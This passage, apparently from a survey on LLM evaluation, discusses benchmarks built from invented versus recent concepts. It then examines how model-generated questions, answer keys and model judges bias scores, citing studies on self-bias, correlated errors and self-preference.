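Making invented concepts out of real ones creates a problem, because information about the real concept can interfere with a model's answers about the invented one. When Yin and colleagues added a description of the parent organism to the prompt, accuracy on the questions about differences fell from 47% to 35% for Vicuna and from 41% to 25% for ChatGLM, two of the smaller models. Describing an unrelated organism instead reduced ChatGLM's accuracy only to 35%, so distraction alone does not explain its drop.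 For Vicuna, the unrelated organism lowered accuracy almost as much as the parent did.

Knowledge of the parent can also help a model, because some of the reading questions cover properties that the artificial organism inherited. A model that guesses from the name that an Alcuna resembles an alpaca could give the right diet without reading the description. The organism is new, but the answer follows from older knowledge, as it did for the Barron Trump claim. A benchmark builder could ask the questions without the description and discard those that models answer correctly.

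### Giving real phrases a different meaning

SLANG, the benchmark built from Urban Dictionary, includes a second set of questions that gives real expressions invented meanings. Mei and colleagues took the phrases that had passed their novelty filters and replaced the main elements of each definition with unrelated ones. GPT-4 then wrote a new usage example to fit the altered definition. The tested model is given the phrase and the example and must explain what the phrase means. An answer counts as correct if a program rates it as similar enough to the stored definition.

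The table gives accuracy in per cent, first when Mei and colleagues simply asked for the meaning and then when they asked the model to reason step by step:

| Model | Real meaning, asked directly | Altered meaning, asked directly | Real meaning, step by step | Altered meaning, step by step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 47.2 | 21.0 | 79.3 | 62.6 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 51.4 | 23.1 | 81.2 | 64.7 |
| Mistral 7B | 43.1 | 20.0 | 68.5 | 56.2 |
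| Llama 2 7B | 40.5 | 13.7 | 64.4 | 44.5 |

Models did much worse on the altered meanings. A likely reason is that the wording of a real phrase often hints at its meaning, and the hint becomes misleading once the meaning changes. The altered examples may also be less natural. It is less likely that the models already knew some of the real meanings, which would mean that the novelty filters had missed them. A larger model would be expected to remember more rare slang, but the gap when models are asked directly is about the same for GPT-4 (26.2 points) as for the small Llama 2 (26.8).

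Results from Mei and colleagues' prompting method support the idea that the phrase itself misleads the models. In one step, the model sees the example with the phrase hidden and works out the meaning from the context alone. With this method, GPT-4 scored 88.2% on the real meanings and 84.9% on the altered ones, nearly closing the gap.

### Newer invented material

FictionalQA, a more recent project, supplies invented facts for experiments in which researchers deliberately train a model on them and measure what it remembers. Its builders do not consider it a benchmark in the usual sense, because the facts have no practical use. They suit these experiments because the model could not have learned them anywhere else.

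*Pre-training interventions, ex post facto* (2026) compares made-up people, places and organisations with real and fictional ones in tests of what a model believes. To check that the made-up names did not already exist, the researchers searched the web for each one, such as "Rhaela Durcett" and "Dornwick Plateau", and found no match. They also asked Llama 3.3 70B about all 156 candidates and dropped four made-up names that the model did not reliably treat as unreal.

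*LLMs are not stochastic parrots* tests models on invented rules of language instead of invented things. The models receive a description of each rule but no examples, and the rules are designed so that familiar patterns of English often lead to the wrong answer. Some models still produced translations that matched the answer key exactly. Recall can hardly explain a correct answer when the most familiar wording is wrong, so such rules are useful for testing reasoning.

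### Choosing between invented and recent concepts

Invented concepts are more certain to be new to a model than recent news is. Yin and colleagues argue that benchmark builders can never be sure that recent news is absent from a model's training data, because many developers do not disclose what they train on. They add that models with different cutoffs need different recent questions, which makes comparisons unfair, while an invented organism is equally new to every model. An invented name or combination of properties could still match something real by accident, but builders can search for such matches without knowing any model's cutoff.

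Real concepts are better than invented ones for predicting how a model will handle real novelty. A new tax credit comes with exceptions, official guidance and connections to older laws. An invented organism with randomly chosen traits may combine some that no animal could, so a model that does badly on it might still do well on a newly discovered species. Davidson and colleagues found that models have trouble telling fictitious names from real new ones, but their test used only names, so it doesn't show that reasoning about invented and new concepts is equally hard.

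Answers to questions about invented concepts are true by definition, so a later news correction can't make them wrong. But nobody can look them up, so if the builder's description contradicts itself, no outside source can settle the answer. For the same reason, invented claims are unsuitable for a test like He and colleagues', which measures the ability to find evidence on the web.

Yin and colleagues expect artificial knowledge to remain valid for a long time, but they published their benchmark, so later models may have been trained on it. *M-GATE* (2026), a multilingual benchmark, warns that nobody can undo contamination, so it keeps its test questions private. Sun and colleagues' experiment with questions about invented people and places showed that invented facts are no safer once they are public.

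Invented concepts are easier to replace than real ones. With a program like Yin and colleagues', a benchmark builder can make thousands of new organisms the day before a test, rather than waiting for new events to appear in the news. *Measuring what Matters* likewise recommends generating tasks by program to keep a benchmark current. However, models can become familiar with the program itself if developers train them on many artificial organisms made by the same four operations.

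A benchmark builder can also combine the two approaches by changing a detail of a real recent concept, such as the income limit of a new tax credit. The supplied rules would include the altered limit, and an answer that used the real one would show that the model was relying on memory. The prompt would need to label the rules as hypothetical, because otherwise a model might reasonably correct the altered limit.

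## Experiments on the generator's biases and errors

A language model that writes benchmark questions can put its own mistakes and habits into them, whether the benchmark uses real or invented concepts. If that model then takes the test, its score may be too high. To measure this, researchers ask several models to write a benchmark each, test every model on every benchmark, and compare the results with those from a human-written test.

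### How much a model gains on its own test

A high score on a model's own test may only mean that the test is easy. Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *SILENCER*, therefore compare the model with a group of reference models that take the same test. Generator self-bias is the amount by which a model's relative score is higher on its own test than on a human-written one:

B = (a_own / m_own) − (a_human / m_human).

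Here a is the model's accuracy on a test and m is the reference models' average accuracy on the same test. Suppose the reference models average 0.60 on both tests, and a model scores 0.80 on its own test and 0.72 on the human test. Its self-bias is 0.80/0.60 − 0.72/0.60 = 1.33 − 1.20 = 0.13, which here corresponds to eight percentage points of accuracy.

Seven models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Haiku and Gemini 2.0 Flash, wrote tests of mathematics and language understanding. The human-written tests were MATH, a set of competition problems, and MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU. Self-bias averaged 0.103 in mathematics and 0.058 in language understanding. All seven models are now old, so current models may show more or less self-bias.

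The figures for individual models are less reliable than these averages, because some models had probably seen the human tests in training. Yuan and colleagues ran a check that predicts a model's score on a public test from its scores on newly written tests. It flagged two of the seven models in mathematics and four in language understanding. The flagged models' relative scores on the human tests were too high, so the formula understates their self-bias and overstates the other models' self-bias.

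This problem does not affect the averages, because the seven models were also the reference group. Their relative scores on any test average exactly 1, whatever they had memorised. An average self-bias of 0.103 therefore means that models scored about 10% above the group's mean on their own tests.

However, the relative score is a ratio, so it gives more weight to gaps on hard tests. A lead of 10 points adds 0.50 to the score if the group averages 20%, but only 0.125 if it averages 80%. If stronger models write harder tests, that alone could produce a small positive average.

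### Wrong keys, topics and style

A generator could gain from mistakes in its answer key, from choosing topics it knows well, or from wording that it finds easy to understand. Yuan and colleagues measured each part separately by changing one element of a test at a time:

| Part | Test used to measure it | Mathematics | Language understanding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong answer keys | Human questions with the model's own key | 0.0921 | 0.0545 |
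| Choice of topics | The model's questions, reworded and answered by o3-mini | 0.0247 | 0.0077 |
| Style | Human questions reworded by the model, with the human key | 0.0205 | 0.0061 |

Wrong answer keys account for 67% of the sum of the three parts of self-bias in mathematics and 80% in language understanding. The parts add up to more than the total self-bias (0.137 compared with 0.103 in mathematics), so they overlap or the experiment overstates some of them. The estimate for topics is the least certain. Having people reword and answer that many questions was impractical, so OpenAI's o3-mini did this instead. Two of the seven generators are also OpenAI models and may make the same mistakes.

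Wrong answers in the key favour the generator when it repeats its own mistakes. Suppose it writes 1,000 questions and gives the wrong answer in the key for 100 of them. The generator and another model each answer 70% of the other 900 correctly, so each gets 630 points. On the 100 questions with wrong keys, the generator repeats 80 of its mistakes, while the other model chooses the same wrong answer 20 times. The generator scores 71% and the other model 65%, although they are equally good. A model that answered every question correctly would score only 90%.

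The size of this advantage is

gap = w · (r_g − r_o),

where *w* is the share of wrong keys, and r_g and r_o are the rates at which the generator and the other model repeat them. In the example, 0.10 × (0.80 − 0.20) gives six points. A share of 10% is realistic, since o3-mini judged that about 12% of the keys in the generated mathematics tests were wrong.

Yuan and colleagues also prove that models do better on average with their own keys. Let p_i(y) be the probability that model i gives the answer y to a question, and let T be the number of models. E_self is the expected score when each model wrote the key it answers against, and E_cross is the expected score when a randomly chosen model wrote it. Then

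E_self − E_cross = (1 / 2T²) Σ_i Σ_j Σ_y [p_i(y) − p_j(y)]².

Squares cannot be negative, so E_self is never smaller. Suppose a question has two options, and model A chooses the first 90% of the time while model B chooses it 50% of the time. A's answers match its own key 82% of the time and B's match its own 50% of the time, for an average of 66%. When a randomly chosen model writes the key instead, the average is 58%.

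The formula doesn't include the correct answer, so the advantage comes from a model's consistency, not its knowledge. The advantage holds only on average. In the example, B agrees with A's key exactly as often as with its own.

### Correcting and pooling the questions

Yuan and colleagues propose four remedies. First, the generators combine their lists of topics, and each writes questions from the combined list. They then reword one another's questions. To correct the answer keys, every generator answers each question, and the generator that wrote it reviews all the answers and the reasoning behind them before choosing a final key. Finally, a program pools the questions into one test.

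The pool gives more weight to generators whose tests agree with the rest. The program starts with equal weights and calculates every model's score on the pooled test. It then sets each generator's weight in proportion to the correlation between the models' scores on that generator's test and their pooled scores, counting negative correlations as zero. It recalculates the pooled scores with the new weights and updates the weights again until they settle.

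The table shows the effect on self-bias and on the correlation between models' scores on the generated test and the human one. The starting values differ slightly from the averages above, probably because these runs used a larger group of reference models.

| Test | Mathematics: self-bias | Mathematics: correlation | Language: self-bias | Language: correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One generator, no remedies | 0.121 | 0.786 | 0.080 | 0.682 |
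| Topics, wording and keys corrected | 0.100 | 0.837 | 0.052 | 0.715 |
| Also pooled with equal weights | 0.022 | 0.922 | 0.008 | 0.795 |
| Also pooled with adjusted weights | 0.014 | 0.939 | 0.001 | 0.834 |

Across three subjects and two ways of generating questions, the full method raised the average correlation from 0.655 to 0.833 and cut self-bias from 0.113 to 0.009. It used about 30% more computing than generation without the remedies.

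Pooling accounted for most of the reduction in self-bias. Correcting the keys alone lowered self-bias in mathematics only from 0.121 to 0.111, which is surprisingly little if wrong keys cause most of the bias. This is probably because few keys changed for the better. o3-mini judged 87.7% of the mathematics keys correct before the correction and 89.2% after. The model that wrote each question still made the final decision and could keep its mistake after reading a better answer.

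Much of the benefit of pooling comes from dilution. If three generators contribute equally, each writes a third of the questions, so a self-bias of 0.100 should shrink to about 0.033. Yuan and colleagues measured 0.031 with three generators and 0.008 with seven. Adjusting the weights made almost no difference with three generators and only a small difference with seven.

When several models write the questions, each still has an advantage over tested models that wrote none. With three generators, each keeps about a third of the advantage it would have as the only generator. A benchmark builder can avoid this bias by not testing the generators. *TiEBe*, the benchmark of world events, used DeepSeek-V3 to write the questions and grade the answers but did not test it.

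Interpreting the rise in correlation also requires some caution because several models had probably trained on the human tests. A generated test with no leakage would not reproduce their inflated scores, so its correlation with the human test would be below 1.

### Mistakes that generators share

These remedies assume that different models make different mistakes. In the example with 100 wrong keys, suppose the other model also repeats 80 of them. Both models then score 71%, so the generator has no advantage, but the 100 keys are still wrong. A self-bias near zero therefore doesn't show that a test is accurate.

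None of the remedies would catch such mistakes. The other generators would confirm the wrong answer when asked to correct the key, and pooling would add more questions with the same mistake. The generators that share it would even get higher weights, because their tests agree with one another.

Models share many mistakes. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared the answers of 71 models to about 14,000 four-option questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time, while random wrong choices would match a third of the time. Models from the same company agreed more often, and so did pairs of accurate models, even from different companies. A benchmark builder who chooses the strongest model from each company may therefore get less variety than expected.

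This result also makes the wrong-key example more realistic. A model that gets 30% of questions wrong, and gives the same wrong answer as the generator in 60% of the cases where both are wrong, would repeat about 18 of the 100 wrong keys. The real number is probably higher, because generators tend to make mistakes on questions that other models also find hard.

Kim and colleagues then used one model's answers as the answer key for all the others. Models less accurate than the one that wrote the key scored too high because they received credit for sharing its mistakes. More accurate models scored too low because they lost marks whenever they were right and the key was wrong. An answer key written by an older model may therefore hide some of the progress made by newer ones.

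Asking more models does not necessarily produce a more accurate answer key. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. On 98.4% of the questions, at least one model chose the right answer, but the vote often went to a wrong one. An answer key set by majority vote would have been wrong on about one question in six.

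Near-total agreement among models can still help find faulty questions if a person wrote the answer key. In *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024), at least 36 of 37 models chose the same option on seven MMLU-Pro questions where the key marked that option wrong. In six of the seven, the key was wrong or more than one option was correct.

### When a model also marks the answers

Multiple-choice questions need no judge, but models often mark free-text answers, and this can add to the generator's advantage. In *When LLMs Benchmark Themselves*, Xu, Agrawal and colleagues (2025) studied translation into English from Bemba, Kurdish, Aymara and Luo. Three models each wrote 200 texts per language, translated all the texts, and ranked the translations. On average, each model ranked itself first on its own benchmark.

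To separate writing from judging, the researchers also scored the translations with an independent program. The table shows how many places higher each model ranked on its own benchmark than on the other two models' benchmarks:

| Model | Model wrote the texts only | Model wrote the texts and judged |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.12 | 0.26 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.24 | 0.29 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 0.09 | 0.55 |

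GPT-4.1's advantage comes mostly from writing the texts, and Claude's mostly from judging. The advantage from writing may come partly from repetitive text. In Aymara and Bemba, 22% of Gemini's texts repeated many short phrases, and Gemini translated its own repetitive texts better than the other models did. Xu and colleagues found that the advantage from writing was about a third smaller for Gemini and GPT-4.1 in the most varied quarter of the texts than in the least varied quarter, and that it disappeared for Claude. They warn that having another model reword the texts could introduce that model's bias instead.

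The effect was much smaller for texts written in English, which is encouraging because most of the benchmarks of recent concepts discussed so far are in English. But it persisted in a second experiment with chat questions, where GPT-4.1 ranked itself about 0.2 places higher in English, Korean and Bemba alike, so poor command of a language cannot be the only cause.

Self-preference is not always a mistake, since a judge may prefer its own answer because it is better. Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?*, using tasks with known answers. On mathematics questions where exactly one of two answers was correct, Qwen2.5-72B was right about 97% of the time when it chose its own answer. But when its own answer was wrong, it still chose it 86% of the time. Reasoning at length before giving a verdict reduced this problem. A generator that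 checks its own answer key faces the same difficulty, because it is least reliable on the questions it got wrong.

The direction of the bias also varies between models. In *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*, Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026) had 20 models compare their own answers with others of about equal quality. Each model's score was how often it chose its own answer in both orders of presentation, minus how often it chose one particular answer when neither was its own. Eight models favoured their own answers, nine favoured those of other models, and three showed no clear preference. LongCat-Flash-Chat had the strongest preference for its own answers (0.31), and Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the strongest against its own (−0.23).

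Two other models decided which answers were equally good, and their scores agreed only moderately, so some apparent bias may reflect differences in quality that their scores didn't capture. Still, the results suggest that a builder can't correct for self-preference by subtracting the same amount from every judge's scores for its own answers. Having the judges compare answers separately on relevance, accuracy, depth, logic and clarity reduced the bias of strongly biased models by 31.5% on average.

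### What changes with recent concepts

Yuan and colleagues' tests covered mathematics, language understanding and common sense, which the generator and the tested models had all learned. With recent concepts, the effect of a wrong answer key depends on how the generator learned about them.

When the generator writes questions from memory, it is not one of the tested models. A tested model that has never read about a concept can't have learned the generator's false facts about it. If the generator gives the wrong income limit for a new tax credit, for example, all the older models will lose the point unless they guess the same number. Such errors make scores less accurate but don't systematically favor any model.

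Pooling several newer generators would help only if they have learned different facts. Suppose newspapers reported one income limit when the government proposed the credit, and parliament later changed the limit. Generators trained mostly on the early reports would all give the old limit, so pooling them would not correct the error.

A model that generates questions from a supplied source may also be one of the models tested. The wrong-key problem returns if it misreads a definition the same way when writing a question and when answering it. Supplying a source should make such mistakes rarer, although the audits of model-written questions found that some remain. If 5% of the keys were wrong and the models repeated those errors at the same rates as in the earlier example, the generator would gain three points.

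### GPT-4 on a test written by GPT-4

*NewTerm* partially tests this with real new words. The June 2023 version of GPT-4 wrote and filtered the questions, and it also scored highest of all the models tested when given the definitions. *NewTerm* warns that using this version as a filter may have raised the scores of GPT models, especially the score of the June 2023 version itself.

Claude 2.1 wrote a second version of the 2022 test about the same 300 terms, which allows an estimate of the effect. Fifteen models took both tests. With definitions, GPT-4 scored 98.9% on its own questions and 94.6% on Claude's, while the group averaged 75.0% and 74.8%, respectively. Using Claude's test in place of the human one in Yuan and colleagues' formula gives a self-bias of about 0.05, close to their average for language understanding. GPT-3.5, from the same company, did slightly worse relative to the group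 on GPT-4's test than on Claude's, so there is no sign that it benefited too.

GPT-4's lead over Llama 3 70B, its closest rival among these models, also depends on who wrote the test and whether people checked it. The figures are in percentage points:

| Test on the 2022 terms | Lead with definitions | Lead without definitions |
|---|---|---|
| Written by Claude 2.1, checked by people | 1.2 | 3.4 |
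| Written by GPT-4, checked by people | 2.8 | 2.9 |
| Written by GPT-4, unchecked | 3.7 | 3.4 |

With definitions, GPT-4's lead grows as its influence on the test increases. On the questions that people had rejected, the published averages imply that GPT-4 matched the answer key about 97% of the time, while Llama 3 70B and Claude 3 Opus matched it about 89% of the time. Wrong answer keys should produce this pattern, and it suggests that the human check removed part of GPT-4's advantage. Without definitions, the lead does not show this trend, perhaps because unfamiliar words cause far more errors than wrong keys do.

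The differences are small, and GPT-4 led this group on both versions of the test, so its lead does not depend on having written the questions. No Claude model took the test written by Claude 2.1, so it is unknown whether Claude 2.1 would have had a similar advantage.

When several questions about a term passed the filters, the builders kept the one that was hardest for Llama 2 7B to predict. They did this to obtain difficult questions, but it may also have made the test harder for Llama models than for others, even though Llama 2 7B wrote none of the questions.

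### Which places and concepts a generator knows

A generator can also bias a benchmark by what it leaves out. *TiEBe* measured how well nine models could recall notable events from 22 countries and a set of international events. Accuracy was at least 20 percentage points lower for 12 of the countries than for the United States, and the largest gap was 41 points. Much of this disparity is not due to knowledge cutoffs, since nine countries still had gaps of at least 20 points on events from before 2023, which all the models' training data should cover.

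On those earlier events, average accuracy had a rank correlation of 0.73 with the size of a country's economy, but only 0.15 with its population. The models seem to have more knowledge of countries that are written about more online. The questions could also explain some of the difference in accuracy, since events from countries with little coverage may be more obscure or have less detailed sources.

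These results measure how well models recall events they are given, not which concepts they would choose for a benchmark. But a generator that knows little about the Democratic Republic of Congo will probably propose few concepts from there and describe more of them wrongly. Pooling generators would not solve this, because all nine models had large regional gaps in recall.

Language had less effect than region. For 10 of the 16 countries where the main language is not English, asking in that language changed average accuracy by less than three points. Accuracy fell sharply in Amharic (Ethiopia) and Tok Pisin (Papua New Guinea). DeepSeek-V3 translated the questions, so poor translations may have caused part of the drop.

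Dated sources also cover countries unevenly. *TiEBe* draws its events from Wikipedia's yearly summaries for each country and the articles those summaries cite. It has 849 questions about New Zealand, which has about five million people, and 248 about Nigeria, which has more than 200 million. To make a benchmark more even, its builder would have to set a quota for each country and look for local sources to fill it.

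There is weaker evidence that a generator choosing from memory would favour famous terms. *NewTerm* includes a further test of about 1,200 randomly chosen terms, sorted by how many Google results they had before the dictionaries added them. ChatGPT generally did better on terms more common online. The most common terms were an exception in two of the three tasks, probably because many were familiar words with new meanings. This evidence is only indirect, because the test measures how well a model understands terms it is given.

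*NewTerm* also found little overlap in the new terms that different model families had learned, so a list from one generator may omit many concepts that another would include. Combining lists from several companies' models should reduce these omissions, though not for places that all the models cover poorly.
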